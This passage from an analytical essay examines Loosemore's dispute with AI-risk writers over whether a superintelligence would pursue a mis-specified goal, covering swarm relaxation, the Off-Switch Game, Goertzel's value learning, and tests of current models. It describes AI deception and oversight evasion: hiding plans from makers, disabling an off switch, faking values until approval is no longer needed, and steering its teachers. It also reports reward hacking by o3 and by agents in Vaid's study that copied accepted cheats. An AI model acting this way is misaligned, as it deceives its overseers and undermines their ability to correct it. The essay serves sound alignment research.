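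Loosemore can fairly reject the charge about values, since he never says that the AI would be kind. He does, however, assume that the AI would count the dopamine plan as an error in its own reasoning. The plan is an error by the standard of what the programmers wanted, but the two sides disagree about whether the AI would judge itself by that standard.

### Knowing what people meant and caring about it

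The best-known reply is Rob Bensinger's 2013 LessWrong post, which answers the 2012 essay but applies equally to the later paper. Bensinger imagines a man who summons a superintelligence, wishes for his values to be fulfilled, and ends up in a heap of ashes. The man reasons that a superintelligence can't have been too stupid to understand him or too weak to help, and that nobody made it hate him. He concludes that the disaster can't have happened, but he has overlooked the possibility that the superintelligence knows what he meant and doesn't care.

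A superintelligence would probably know what its makers meant better than they do. But that knowledge would be part of its beliefs, which are separate from its goal, and learning a fact does not by itself give an agent a new goal. For example, a tobacco company may know exactly what its customers' doctors want without wanting it too.

In terms of expected utility, the AI's beliefs are the probabilities P, and its goal is the function U. Suppose the smile-counter becomes 99.9 percent sure that its makers wanted happiness and used smiles only as a sign of it. Its function still counts smiles, so learning this doesn't change how it ranks its plans. Helping people still scores 8 × 10⁹, and making images still scores 0.01 × 10²⁰, or 10¹⁸.

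The discovery could affect the AI's decision indirectly, because makers who wanted happiness would try to stop it from making tiny images, lowering its chance of success. But even if that chance fell from 1 percent to one in a million, making images would still score 10¹⁴, far more than helping people. Knowing what its makers wanted would mainly give the AI a reason to hide the plan from them.

The AI may choose differently if its utility depends on what its makers meant. Suppose it uses the version of the function that gives no credit beyond the first 8 billion, and it is 90 percent confident of pleasing 8 billion people and 99 percent confident of making 8 billion images, with no credit if it fails. If only smiles count, helping people scores 7.2 billion and making images scores 7.92 billion, so the AI makes images. If the function instead counts whatever the makers had in mind, and the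 AI is 99.9 percent sure they meant happiness, the images have only a one in a thousand chance of counting. Their score falls to 7.92 million, while helping people still scores about 7.2 billion, so the AI helps people.

Loosemore's intuition is sound for this kind of AI, which uses its understanding of people to decide what to do and behaves better as that understanding improves. But the designers would still have to write the function carefully. If they forgot the cap and the AI had a 1 percent chance of making 10²⁰ images, the remaining doubt of one in a thousand would be enough to give the images a score of 10¹⁵, and the AI would go back to making them.

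Bensinger argues that programmers can't simply tell an AI to do what they mean, because they have to write its first version, which he calls the seed, before it is clever enough to understand them. They can't ask the finished superintelligence how to write the seed. They could instruct the seed to adopt good values as soon as it can understand them, but they would still have to express "good values" in terms the seed can use. If they got this slightly wrong, the seed would grow into something that pursues the wrong thing very well. Understanding what people mean may even be harder to program than valuing what they value, since "meaning" could turn out to involve thousands of separate problems. Bensinger grants that some piece of code might make an AI care about its programmers' true intentions, but he says that finding it would solve the problem of making a friendly AI, not show that the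 problem never existed.

The timing argument is weaker for AI systems trained on human writing because, as Carlsmith notes, they learn early what words like "honesty" mean. Their developers can therefore rely on ideas the system already has instead of spelling out every human value in code. Bensinger's distinction between knowing and caring still applies, because the developers have to get the system to act on those ideas.

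In a long 2013 reply, Loosemore complained that Bensinger kept answering an argument he had not made. He asked people to imagine an AI whose goal is a class of results, X. The AI describes X in words, and everyone agrees that its goal code fits the description. Later, the code calls for an action that violates every feature of X the AI had listed. Loosemore thought that any sensible version of the goal code would include an instruction to compare planned actions with the verbal description and to shut down if they didn't match. The AI would be as motivated to make this comparison as to do anything else, because the instruction would be part of its goal.

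A commenter replied that the AI's goal had always been something other than X, called Z, which looked like X until the AI had more options, and that everything the AI did was consistent with Z. Loosemore conceded that such an AI could exist, but said this was a different scenario from the one he was criticising. In Muehlhauser's scenario, the AI sincerely tries to make people happy and sincerely believes that the drip will do it.

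Loosemore has a point about how people tell these stories. Muehlhauser did write of a machine "successfully designed with motivations of benevolence" that goes wrong, and it's hard to see how a truly benevolent machine could force people into jars while they begged it to stop. An AI that did this would either not be benevolent or be making a stupid mistake. But people who worry about AI risk can change the story without giving up much of their argument. In the revised version, the AI maximizes something its designers had hoped would amount to benevolence, and it is right about how to get more of it.

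### The quarrel over infallibility

In the 2015 discussion, critics denied that anyone believed in the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. One agreed that the doctrine was crazy, but wrote that Yudkowsky expects the AI to listen to people's protests, understand them and update its beliefs. In this account, the AI would then carry on anyway, because its beliefs about what people want have little to do with its goal.

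Loosemore answered that he had asked Omohundro at the symposium, and that Omohundro accepted without hesitation that the doctrine was implicit in all the kinds of AI that he and the others were discussing. This is Loosemore's own recollection, and it's weaker evidence than it seems, because the meaning of "the doctrine" was in dispute. Omohundro could easily have agreed that a utility maximizer won't give up its utility function when people object to it, without accepting the much stranger claim that it can't notice its own mistakes.

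Another commenter proposed a better name for what Loosemore had described: the infallibility of goals. An AI can fully accept that its reasoning may be wrong and still treat nothing as evidence against its final goal. If its goal is to make people's brain chemistry match a certain pattern, it may welcome advice about brain chemistry, but arguments about true happiness or human rights will be irrelevant to that goal. If its goal is to do whatever its programmers say will make people happy, they can convince it that it misheard them, but not that it should listen to the rest of humanity instead.

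Loosemore defended his name for the doctrine with a story about a robot gardener. The robot has to pick strawberries, and its planning system selects a flamethrower for the job. The robot knows it will deliver smears of charcoal to the kitchen, and it can hear the people there shouting at it to stop. It also knows that bad programming led it to this plan and now compels it to carry it out. Loosemore said that a robot that goes ahead anyway is acting as though it believed its planning system was always right, and that this was all he meant by the doctrine.

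A critic noticed that the definition had shifted. In the paper, the AI does something foolish because it can't consider that its reasoning was wrong, whereas the robot gardener knows the plan is foolish but feels compelled to carry it out. Loosemore said that he had meant something close to the second description all along, and that the distinction hardly mattered because the people who invented these AIs had never thought clearly about what was going on inside them. He also agreed that Yudkowsky's institute did not think the danger came from AIs that believed themselves infallible, and said that he had only been labelling a kind of behaviour.

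The shift does matter, because step 4 needs two conflicting beliefs. A doctor who knows that one in twenty of her diagnoses is wrong can still treat every patient according to her best diagnosis without claiming to be infallible. She has to do something, and her best diagnosis gives each patient the best chance. An AI that knows it is fallible and acts on its best estimate is in the same position. It can even account for its fallibility by lowering the probability it assigns to its plan working.

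The flamethrower is also a poor analogy for the dopamine drip. Burning strawberries defeats the robot's goal of delivering them, so a competent planner would drop that plan and pick them by hand. The smile-counter's plan, however, achieves its goal. Loosemore could make the cases alike by supposing that the robot's real goal was to heat strawberries, but then the charcoal in the kitchen would no longer be evidence that its planning system had gone wrong.

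One participant compared a bad utility function to a bug in the AI's arithmetic. If programmers force the AI to use a faulty adding routine, it will get its sums wrong and won't find out by checking them, because it will use the same routine for the check. Loosemore could fairly reply that the AI would discover the fault when its bridges fell down and its predictions failed. But a utility function doesn't predict anything, so no experiment can show the AI that it should have been counting happiness.

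Other critics accused Loosemore of the "no true Scotsman" fallacy, in which someone protects a claim about Scotsmen by declaring that any who don't fit it aren't true ones. He seemed to be saying that no true superintelligence would put people on a drip. Loosemore replied that if someone says a sea slug bit off a swimmer's leg, it's no fallacy to answer that sea slugs can't do that because they are tiny and have soft mouths. He had likewise given reasons why a machine that couldn't handle context would not be capable of very much. This is a good defence against the charge of arguing by definition, but he still needs to show that a machine that pursues the wrong goal must also be bad at handling context.

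The critic who had renamed the doctrine suggested distinguishing cleverness, the skill of finding plans that score well, from wisdom, which includes seeing when the score no longer measures what people care about. He gave the example of the mathematician George Dantzig, who once had a computer work out the best diet for losing weight and got a recipe that called for 500 gallons of vinegar. The program had solved the problem it was given, and Dantzig's wife, Anne, could laugh at the answer. The program had no information about people, so the example doesn't refute Loosemore, who was writing about machines with a great deal of knowledge. But more knowledge about stomachs would have changed the recipe only if the calculation had used it.

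Loosemore ended his exchange with this critic by deciding that the subject needed a detailed technical book, which he planned to write.

### Which steps fail

Whether a given step holds depends on what the AI refuses to reconsider.

| What the AI will not reconsider | Do the scenarios need this? | Does it conflict with the AI's knowing that it is fallible? |
|---|---|---|
| Its beliefs and plans, whatever the evidence | No | Yes |
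| A final goal that leaves out what its makers meant | Yes, in the older scenarios | No |
| Its opinion of what its makers meant, when its goal is to do what they meant | No | Yes |

If the doctrine is about beliefs and plans, Loosemore is right that a superintelligence could not follow it, but wrong in step 2 to say that the doomsday writers assume it. If it is about goals, those who imagined an AI with a written utility function do assume something like it. But step 4 then fails, because an AI can keep its goal and doubt its reasoning without contradiction. The argument seems to work because the word "conclusions" covers goals as well as beliefs and plans, although a goal is not something the AI has concluded.

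Step 5 fails for a similar reason. An AI that examined its own design would try to repair anything that made it worse at achieving its goal, such as bad arithmetic or overconfident planning. It would not treat the goal itself as a flaw, because a new goal would usually lead to worse results as judged by the current one. Self-repair might therefore make a smile-counting AI much better at pursuing the same goal.

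Step 1 is partly true, since Muehlhauser and Helm did have in mind an AI with a utility function. But the scenarios don't need the transparent symbols and chains of logic in the rest of Loosemore's definition. In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky attacks a plan of Hibbard's in which the AI's values would have come from machine learning, and nobody could have pointed to a symbol in it that meant "smile". Omohundro also expected his drives to appear in machines built from neural networks. The older argument requires an AI, whatever its design, to pursue a goal that isn't corrected when the AI learns more about what its makers intended.

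Some of Loosemore's readers thought he should have argued instead that an AI would have a goal its growing knowledge could never correct only if it were built in a particular way. One of them compared this to a car whose wheels come off at the press of a dashboard button, which engineers could build only by going out of their way. Bensinger shows that an AI could know what its makers meant and not care, which refutes the claim that doomsday scenarios are logically impossible. It doesn't show that most AIs would be like this, or that a careful designer would find it hard to avoid. Loosemore's opponents think avoiding it would be very hard, because any instruction to defer to human intentions is one more thing that programmers can get wrong. Loosemore thinks it would be easy, but his argument that a doomsday AI would contradict itself doesn't support that view.

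## Designs meant to keep an AI's goals open to correction

Loosemore had his own design for a safe AI, which he called swarm relaxation. Other researchers have tried to make an AI unsure what people want, so that it has a reason to let them stop it. Ben Goertzel hopes an AI will take on human values by growing up among people. Any of these designs could prevent the dopamine drip scenario under the right conditions, and much of the disagreement is about how often those conditions would hold.

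### Swarm relaxation

A Canonical Logical AI has a few written goals, so a single badly written one can cause a disaster. In swarm relaxation, a great many simple units would handle both thought and motivation. Each unit keeps adjusting to its neighbors until the system "relaxes" into a state that fits together well. The constraints between units are weak, so the system can violate any of them if enough others favor doing so. An engineer might not be able to say what a single unit stands for, and the system would never explicitly calculate a utility.

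Loosemore gave no equations, but the neural-network research he drew on has a standard one. Let a_i be 1 if unit i is on and 0 if it is off. Each pair of neighbours has a weight w_ij, which is positive if the two units support each other and negative if they conflict. The harmony of the whole state is

H = Σ w_ij a_i a_j

with each pair counted once. A pair adds its weight to the harmony only when both of its units are on. The units take turns. Each one adds up its weights to the neighbours that are on, then switches on if the total is positive and off if it is negative. None of these steps can lower H, so the network climbs until no single change would raise it further. It may stop at a state that is only better than the ones close by.

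Suppose one unit stands for the plan of putting everyone on a dopamine drip. It has a weight of 5 to an active unit for the goal of making people happy. Twenty other active units stand for things the AI knows, such as that people are begging it to stop and that doctors need a patient's consent. Each has a weight of −1 to the plan. Switching the plan on would change the network's harmony by 5 − 20 = −15, so it stays off. A second plan, to help people find company and useful work, has a weight of only 3 to the goal but conflicts with just two of the twenty units. Switching it on would raise the harmony by 3 − 2 = 1, so the network adopts it.

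This design has an advantage over the smile-counting AI, which gives more credit for every extra smile. In the network, the goal can add only 5 to the harmony, however much happiness the drip would produce, so it has something like a cap. But the cap works only while every weight is small. If training raised the goal's weight to 25, the goal would outweigh all twenty objections.

Loosemore saw no sharp line between this design and ordinary engineering. He expected the sanity checks in logical systems to multiply, and he described a swarm relaxation AI as one in which those checks have grown to make up everything the system does.

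As his main evidence, he wrote in 2014 that there were "precisely zero" logic-based systems with anything like general human intelligence, and about seven billion swarm relaxation systems, namely people. He admitted that nobody had built a complete swarm relaxation AI. The most capable AI systems today are neural networks, which supports his doubts about purely logic-based AI, though only tests can show whether their motives are as stable as he hoped. If he is right about how brains work, people are good evidence that minds can work without an explicit utility function. They are weaker evidence that such minds are safe, because some people have ordered massacres and none has had the power of a superintelligence.

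Loosemore trusted the design because, as he told a critic in the 2015 LessWrong discussion, a bad decision would require most of the constraints, probably thousands of them, to fail simultaneously and independently. In the example, the network would adopt the drip only if at least 16 of the 20 objections were missing. If the AI had a one-in-ten chance of failing to learn each objection, and the failures were independent, the chance of failing to learn 16 or more would be about three in ten trillion.

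But the failures might have a common cause. All twenty objections might depend on the AI recognizing the plan as something done to people against their will. Suppose the drug would reach people through the water supply, so nobody would protest, and the AI has a one-in-ten chance of not recognizing this as force. Then it has a one-in-ten chance of losing all twenty objections at once. Constraints learned from the same examples could easily share a blind spot like this, and adding thousands more constraints learned from those examples wouldn't remove it.

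Loosemore compared the process to seeing. A scene contains perhaps a thousand clues, and the brain settles on an interpretation that nearly all of them support. His critic replied that people disagree on almost every moral question, so there is no settled answer about how to treat them, and asked what engineers would be training the system to do. The critic imagined an AI that weighed its constraints and decided to sterilize people with genetic abnormalities, a conclusion that some intelligent people have reached. Loosemore complained that examples like this leave out all the constraints against forced sterilization without explaining what happened to them. His argument is stronger for the dopamine drip, which almost everyone would reject. On questions that divide people, the constraints would conflict, and the result would depend on whether someone had weighted them correctly.

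Swarm relaxation also gives people no special power to correct the AI. An order to stop would be one more weak constraint, and Loosemore stressed that such a system never has to satisfy all of its constraints at once. If the other constraints favored a plan by a total of 4 and the order had a weight of −3, the AI would go ahead. Engineers could give the order enough weight to override all the others, but then they would be relying on a single decisive rule again.

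### An AI that is unsure of its goal

Loosemore's checking code would make an AI consult its programmers before it acted. *The Off-Switch Game*, a 2016 paper by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues at Berkeley, examines when an AI would have its own reason to do this. In the game, a robot is considering a plan that has some value U for a person. The robot aims to do what is best for the person but doesn't know U. It can act at once and bypass the person, for instance by disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can describe the plan and wait for the person to approve it or switch the robot off.

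Suppose the robot estimates a 60 percent chance that the plan is worth +10 and a 40 percent chance that it is worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2 on average, and dropping the plan is worth 0. If the robot waits for a person who knows the plan's true value, that person will allow the plan if it is good and stop it if it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average. The robot therefore waits and has no reason to disable the switch.

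In general, the robot's incentive to wait is

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

where π(U) is the probability that the person allows a plan of value U. In the example, Δ is 6 − 0 = 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the person always makes the right choice, Δ is never negative. It is positive whenever the robot thinks the plan could turn out either good or bad. The reason is the same one that makes free information worth having. The person's decision tells the robot whether the plan is good, and the robot can't do worse by finding out.

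This works only if the person's decision depends on U. If the person flipped a coin, waiting would be worth half of −2, or −1, and the robot would do better to drop the plan. It would also learn nothing from being switched off. Nate Soares and others had earlier tried to adjust an AI's utility function so that it would accept being switched off. At best, the result was an AI that didn't care whether it disabled the switch or switched itself off, whereas a robot that is uncertain about U prefers to keep the switch.

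Real people make mistakes, and a confident robot will take those mistakes into account. The table compares three robots. In the last column, the person makes the wrong choice one time in twenty, whether the plan is good or bad.

| What the robot believes about the plan | Act at once | Drop the plan | Ask someone who never errs | Ask someone who errs 1 time in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% chance of +10, 40% chance of −20 | −2 | 0 | 6 | 5.3 |
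| 99% chance of +10, 1% chance of −20 | 9.7 | 0 | 9.9 | 9.4 |
| Certain of +10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 9.5 |

The very unsure robot should ask unless the person errs more than about 43 percent of the time. The robot that is 99 percent sure gains a little by asking a perfect judge but loses by asking an ordinary one. The certain robot gains nothing by asking a perfect judge and expects to lose half a point by asking an ordinary one, so it has a reason to disable the switch or to describe the plan in whatever way will get approval.

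A robot would sometimes be right to resist being switched off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger an off switch. But a robot can also be wrongly certain that its plan is good. If it is sure that a plan is worth +10 when the plan is really worth −20, it will assume that any attempt to stop it is a mistake. An AI that was certain its makers wanted smiles would disregard their attempts to stop it, just as the car would disregard the toddler's.

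For a robot whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the same trade-off has an exact form:

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here π′(U) measures how quickly the person becomes more willing to allow a plan as its value rises, and C is the event that the person overrules what the robot would have done alone. The robot has more reason to ask as its doubt grows, if the person can tell good plans from bad ones. It has less reason to ask as its own opinion grows stronger, or as the person overrules it more often. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) objected that the original paper derived the robot's best move only under "unrealistic normality and soft-max assumptions", meaning the bell curve and a particular formula for human error. The simple cases in the table don't need either assumption.

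A robot with no idea what people want is useless to them, so designers can't solve the problem by making it as uncertain as possible. In the Berkeley group's calculations, the robot was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it easier to stop but less useful, and its usefulness fell more steeply when it had more options. A company competing to sell capable AI systems would therefore have a reason to prefer more confident ones.

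Doubt also tends to shrink as an AI learns. In the game, the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about U, which its inventors call an important limitation. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs elsewhere, and then decide for itself. Even a robot that only watches people for years will move down the table from the first row toward the last. If it has learned what they really want, this may do little harm. The dangerous case is an AI whose list of possible goals never included the right one. It could become nearly certain of the best wrong answer on the list, and people would then lose the power to correct it.

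*The Off-Switch Game* considers only a single decision, and its robot can't deceive anyone or change what the person wants. Later work has confirmed that the game's result depends on both doubt and trust. *The Veto Variable* (2026) restates these two conditions and points to a study by Milli and three of the game's four inventors on what happens when people are not perfectly rational. In that case, an AI that works out what people want and acts on it can serve them better than one that follows their literal orders. That is welcome if the AI has understood them correctly, but an AI that has misunderstood them would have the same reason to disobey.

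The off-switch game supports Loosemore's view that an AI could consult its makers without being forced to. But the AI's designers would have to give it the right kind of uncertainty about what people want and keep it from becoming certain too soon.

### Goertzel's hope of raising an AI among people

In the off-switch game, the person's values stay the same and the robot only has to discover them. Goertzel expects the values of both people and machines to keep changing, so he is more interested in how an AI acquires its goals than in giving it a permanent one. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (2012), a paper for the IEET's *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, he and Joel Pitt had already listed ways to make an AGI more likely to be friendly. They thought it unlikely that anyone could guarantee friendliness, but they denied that people therefore had to choose between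 holding AGI back and developing it recklessly.

In a review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Goertzel (2015) argued that stories about an AI pursuing smiling faces to disastrous ends show that simplistic ways of building and instructing an AI fail, but reveal little about AI in general. He suggested an AI that "implicitly absorbs complex human values from its interactions" instead of maximizing a written function. He acknowledged that such an AI could "still learn the wrong lessons", or could behave well while weak and turn on people later.

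Goertzel gave the idea a more definite form in 2016. In *Infusing Advanced AGIs with Human-Like Value Systems*, he proposed a Value Learning Thesis and a Value Evolution Thesis, which he called "far from definitively proven" but more solid than Bostrom's orthogonality and convergence theses. In an essay on the IEET's site, he explains that Loosemore's article had started him thinking. He did not fully follow its reasoning, but thought he understood the intuition and wanted a claim he could justify more clearly.

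The Value Learning Thesis is about a system that grows from below human intelligence to the human level. Its teachers must instruct it in some variety of human values with "reasonable consistency and thoroughness", both in the abstract and through real dealings with people. It must also have little computing power beyond what it needs to do what they ask. Under these conditions, Goertzel thinks the system will very likely act on human values and judge other people's actions by them. He applies the thesis to children as well as machines.

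Yudkowsky often says that human values are complicated, and concludes that a mind chosen at random would be unlikely to share them. Goertzel argues that this complexity makes a mind that people have taught more likely to share them, because a system with limited resources will find it easier to have such values than to fake them. Similarly, he says, liars struggle to keep their stories straight, and people who live in a foreign culture often end up sincerely adopting it. He also points to mirror neurons, brain cells that he says allow people to understand others with some of the same machinery they use to be themselves.

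This argument is reasonable for a weak system, but it depends heavily on limited computing power. An AI that became much more capable could probably spare the power to pretend. Faking may also take less computation than Goertzel supposes. Any AI that is good at predicting people needs a detailed model of their values, whether or not it shares them. To deceive its teachers, it would only have to consult that model and do what they would approve of until it no longer needed their approval. An AI could also be sincere and still have learned something slightly different from what its teachers meant. Goertzel grants that the thesis may hold better for some designs than for others, and he wants researchers to find out which and favor those.

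His own design is OpenCog, an open-source AGI project. In an essay on the IEET's site, he proposes giving it goals such as joy, growth, choice, novelty and human fulfillment, described mostly in ordinary language, and telling it not to obsess over the wording. These goals would be "initial seeds" around which the system formed its own. To pursue something as vague as novelty, it would need rough approximations. He admits that bad ones could fool it into thinking it was experiencing novelty when it wasn't, or convince it that better approximations weren't worth the effort. He says the same could happen with the goal of pleasing people. Hibbard's happiness detector could go wrong in a similar way, but OpenCog would also have people around to correct it.

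Goertzel would even let the system change its top-level goals. He thinks a very advanced mind forced to keep goals written by a much simpler one might develop a contorted psychology as it worked around them. He says people have done something similar with the drives evolution gave them, and gives romantic love and birth control as examples. He accepts that the flexibility that lets OpenCog absorb human values could also lead it away from its original goals in "complex and unexpected ways".

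Goertzel expects an OpenCog system to end up with values like its teachers' but more consistent, so that it might, for example, care as much about a starving child on the other side of the world as about one in front of it. When modern values conflicted with older, more tribal ones, the modern ones would generally win. Goertzel notes that people who prefer the older values would be less happy with this, and that the goals he lists closely match his own, including his leaning toward technoprogressivism over libertarianism. A technoprogressive would want to know who chose the teachers, since a company that raised an AI alone could pass on its own values to a machine that affected everyone.

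An AI that is still learning its values may also try to influence what it learns, for the same reason that Bostrom expects an AI to protect its present goals. If it currently values smiles, it has a reason to avoid a lesson that would teach it to value something harder to produce, or to steer its teachers toward something easier. A child who doesn't want to be taught to share has the same motive, but an advanced AI might have much more power over its teachers than a child has over their parents. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong 2015) sets out conditions under which this problem arises and describes an "indifferent" agent that avoids it because it gains nothing by interfering.

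Goertzel's Value Evolution Thesis concerns an AI that has reached the human level and starts to improve itself. He assumes that the AI begins with human values, studies each change beforehand, and reverses any that prove to be obvious mistakes. He also assumes that it accepts substrate independence, the idea that a mind depends more on its patterns of activity than on the material it runs on. Given these assumptions, he predicts that the range of minds the AI might become will closely resemble the range that humans with the same values would become if they upgraded their own brains with similar care.

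Human values might still not survive. Goertzel says that small changes may add up until the latest version seems "bizarre, outrageous or incomprehensible" to its distant predecessors, even though each version was acceptable to the one before. Suppose that every revision keeps 99 percent of the previous version's values and that lost values never return. Only about 37 percent of the original values would remain after 100 revisions, and less than 1 percent after 500. An AI that compared each new version only with the last would never notice anything alarming. It could compare each version with the original instead, but then it could never improve on the values it started with. Goertzel wouldn't want that, and he points out that modern people have dropped many values that cavemen thought essential.

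He also considers the possibility of chaos, in which tiny initial differences lead to enormous differences later. He replies that chaos would make human descendants vary just as widely, so the two ranges of outcomes could still match. This defends the thesis but makes it less reassuring, because two matching ranges could both be full of outcomes that people today would hate.

Competition could make the drift worse. In his 2015 review, Goertzel argues that if superintelligences fought for power, those that insisted on preserving their goals would probably lose to those that cared only about building the most powerful successors. He uses this to argue against the idea that every advanced AI would protect its goals. But if he is right, human values would be a handicap in such a contest whenever they got in the way of winning. Goertzel doesn't think such a simple contest is very likely.

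Goertzel is untroubled by large changes in values, because he thinks today's values would look archaic in a thousand years even without AI. But people have had many generations to argue over each change and get used to it. An AI might go through 500 revisions while the people who taught it are still alive, and the Value Evolution Thesis sets no limit on how fast its values can change.

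## What tests of present AI systems show about the dispute over motivation

Loosemore, Yudkowsky and Goertzel argued about machines that nobody had built. AI models can now hold conversations, write software and work for hours without help, so researchers can test some of what each side expected. Loosemore's 2012 essay implies that AI systems should get better at understanding what people mean as they become more capable. His 2014 paper implies that a machine that dismisses evidence against its plans should never become very capable. Bensinger replied that an AI could know what people want and not care, which implies that a model could understand an instruction and still disobey it.

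### Understanding what people mean

People often mean something other than what they literally say. A man who calls the weather marvelous while waiting for a bus in pouring rain is joking. Bojić, Kovačević and Čabarkapa (2023), in *Does GPT-4 surpass human performance in linguistic pragmatics?*, wrote 20 short dialogues with implied meanings and asked five language models and 147 people to interpret them. The scale ran from 1, for missing even the literal meaning, to 5, for clearly understanding the point. GPT-2 scored 1.05, GPT-3 scored 3.25 and GPT-4 scored 4.80. The best human scored 4.55, while a group of mostly Serbian students averaged 2.80 and a group of Americans averaged 2.34.

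The comparison with people is unreliable because Bojić and colleagues didn't tell participants to look for implied meanings. Someone who understood a remark but answered briefly could have scored lower than a model that explained everything at length. The trend among the models is more informative, and it favors Loosemore, because the more capable GPT models were also much better at grasping what speakers meant. Similarly, Hota and Jokinen (2025), in *Implicature in Interaction*, found that larger models came closer to people's readings of indirect requests, such as a student's remark that they don't know how to start an assignment. Some gaps remain, and *Unveiling the Limits of Large Language Models in Inferring Pragmatic Meaning* (2026) examines one of them, replies that consist only of gestures and other non-verbal signals.

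Acting on a request is harder than interpreting a dialogue, because the AI has to find out which unstated facts matter. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested 16 models on 205 simulated iPhone tasks. In one, the user wants to connect a colleague's wireless earphones so the two of them can listen to a podcast with one earbud each. A helpful assistant would also switch the sound to mono and center the balance, since otherwise each person would hear only part of the recording. In another, the user asks the assistant to delete old documents but doesn't mention that it should keep files with no backup. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3 percent of the scenarios and an average of about 73 percent of the requirements per scenario.

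These scores don't describe everyday use, because Sirdeshmukh and Wetter discarded any scenario that all the leading models passed, and the models couldn't ask the user questions. The kinds of mistakes are more informative. In 156 partial failures, the models often hadn't checked the calendar or the current settings, or had changed the main setting but missed related ones. A careless human assistant makes the same mistakes. Carelessness can destroy irreplaceable files, but it is very different from answering a request for happiness with a dopamine drip. Newer models weren't always more careful. GPT-5 passed 44.9 percent of the scenarios, while its successor, GPT-5.1, passed only 20.5 percent.

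Muehlhauser and Helm's Golem Genie, which recognizes only exact specifications, therefore describes today's language models poorly. Loosemore was right to find this kind of genie implausible, but Yudkowsky's argument doesn't depend on AI systems misunderstanding people.

### Breaking rules they understand

Reward hacking gives researchers a way to test whether models act on what they understand. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, an organization that evaluates advanced AI models, described how OpenAI's model o3 cheated on programming tasks. One task was to write a program that did a calculation as fast as possible. o3 wrote code that searched the computer's memory for the answer the scoring program had already worked out and returned that answer. The code also disabled a feature needed to time the program properly, and the program appeared almost infinitely fast.

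After o3 produced one such plan, METR asked it ten times whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time. On some other tasks it reliably answered "yes", so it may have misunderstood what those users wanted. Its later answers also don't prove that it was considering the user's wishes when it made the plan.

METR therefore tried making those wishes clearer in advance. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a report by Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, reproduces some of the results for one task, which METR ran 20 times with each version of the instructions. With the original instructions, o3 planned to cheat in 16 runs. When METR added a request to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended, o3 planned to cheat in 19. The difference could easily be chance, but the request plainly didn't solve the problem. When the instructions presented the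 task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 still cheated in 14 runs.

METR found cheating in only 0.7 percent of o3's runs on one large set of tasks, but it was more than 43 times as common on another set, perhaps because o3 could see all of the scoring code there. METR also paid people to do well on its tasks and knew of only one who had cheated as the models did, though a few had used simpler tricks, such as starting their clock late. o3 may have treated the tests as a game in which any trick was fair. It also may not have treated the stakes as real, because the story about the scientists was contrived.

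These results fit Bensinger's distinction between knowing and caring well. They don't refute Loosemore's claim that engineers could give an AI checking code with the power to veto its plans, because o3 had no such code. But Loosemore also thought it almost unbelievable that an intelligent system would carry out a plan it recognized as contrary to its makers' wishes, and o3 apparently did so on an ordinary programming task.

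Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, left less room for misunderstanding by writing the rule into every agent's instructions. The study ran 17 preregistered experiments on 20,111 agents, which were separate working copies of six leading models. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test had the wrong expected answer, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade code that merely reproduced the tests' expected answers, and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. In some experiments, agents could also see their teammates' earlier work.

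The table gives results from several of these experiments, all with the same OpenAI model.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat judged by an AI reviewer, which rejected 171 of 172 | 34% |

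Some agents cheated without a teammate's example. When Vaid told agents working alone that the system accepted any code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated. Among agents who weren't told this and had no teammates' work to look at, 4 of 68 cheated.

Vaid gives two explanations. Agents may have taken the acceptance as permission, and they often cited it in their written reasoning. They may also have needed an example of a method that worked, since every honest solution failed the faulty test. If the first explanation is right, the agents took some account of what people wanted, but gave more weight to a hint about what the system tolerated than to an explicit instruction.

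This is awkward for Loosemore, who expected an AI to behave well because it would take a lot of context into account. In these experiments the context was misleading and outweighed the rule, just as an order to stop could be outweighed in a swarm relaxation system. Context could also improve behavior. When the teammate's cheat carried no label, a chat message from an honest agent pointing out the faulty test and the rule cut the number of cheats from 54 to 18 in 84. In a separate experiment, one warning reduced the number of agents that cheated from 61 to 12 in 80, and a second reduced it to 2. Once the system had accepted a cheat, however, 82 percent of agents cheated despite a warning.

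One model, Claude Opus 5.5, followed the rule and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a teammate's accepted cheat. Vaid suggests that differences in training may partly explain this, but notes that other researchers, using a different test, had found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. In a DeepMind experiment with a much larger team, about 24 percent of the agents acted as whistleblowers, according to the technology site tbreak. They checked for fake proofs, warned others or filed complaints, but had no means of stopping the cheats.

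About 80 percent of the agents in Vaid's study were copies of a single model, all the agents worked on programming problems, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. The study is therefore a poor guide to how often AI agents cheat in ordinary work. But it shows that a model given an explicit rule can follow it in one setting and break it in another.

### Capable models that discount evidence

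In discussing the AI's childhood, Loosemore argued that a habit of ignoring evidence should hold a machine back. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents that bear on this argument, in which its Claude models gained access to real organizations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

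Anthropic was most concerned about Claude Mythos 5, a very capable model that kept describing its surroundings as a simulation despite strong evidence that they were real. The runs in the four incidents each lasted about 10 to 34 hours, and much of that time was spent working around obstacles.

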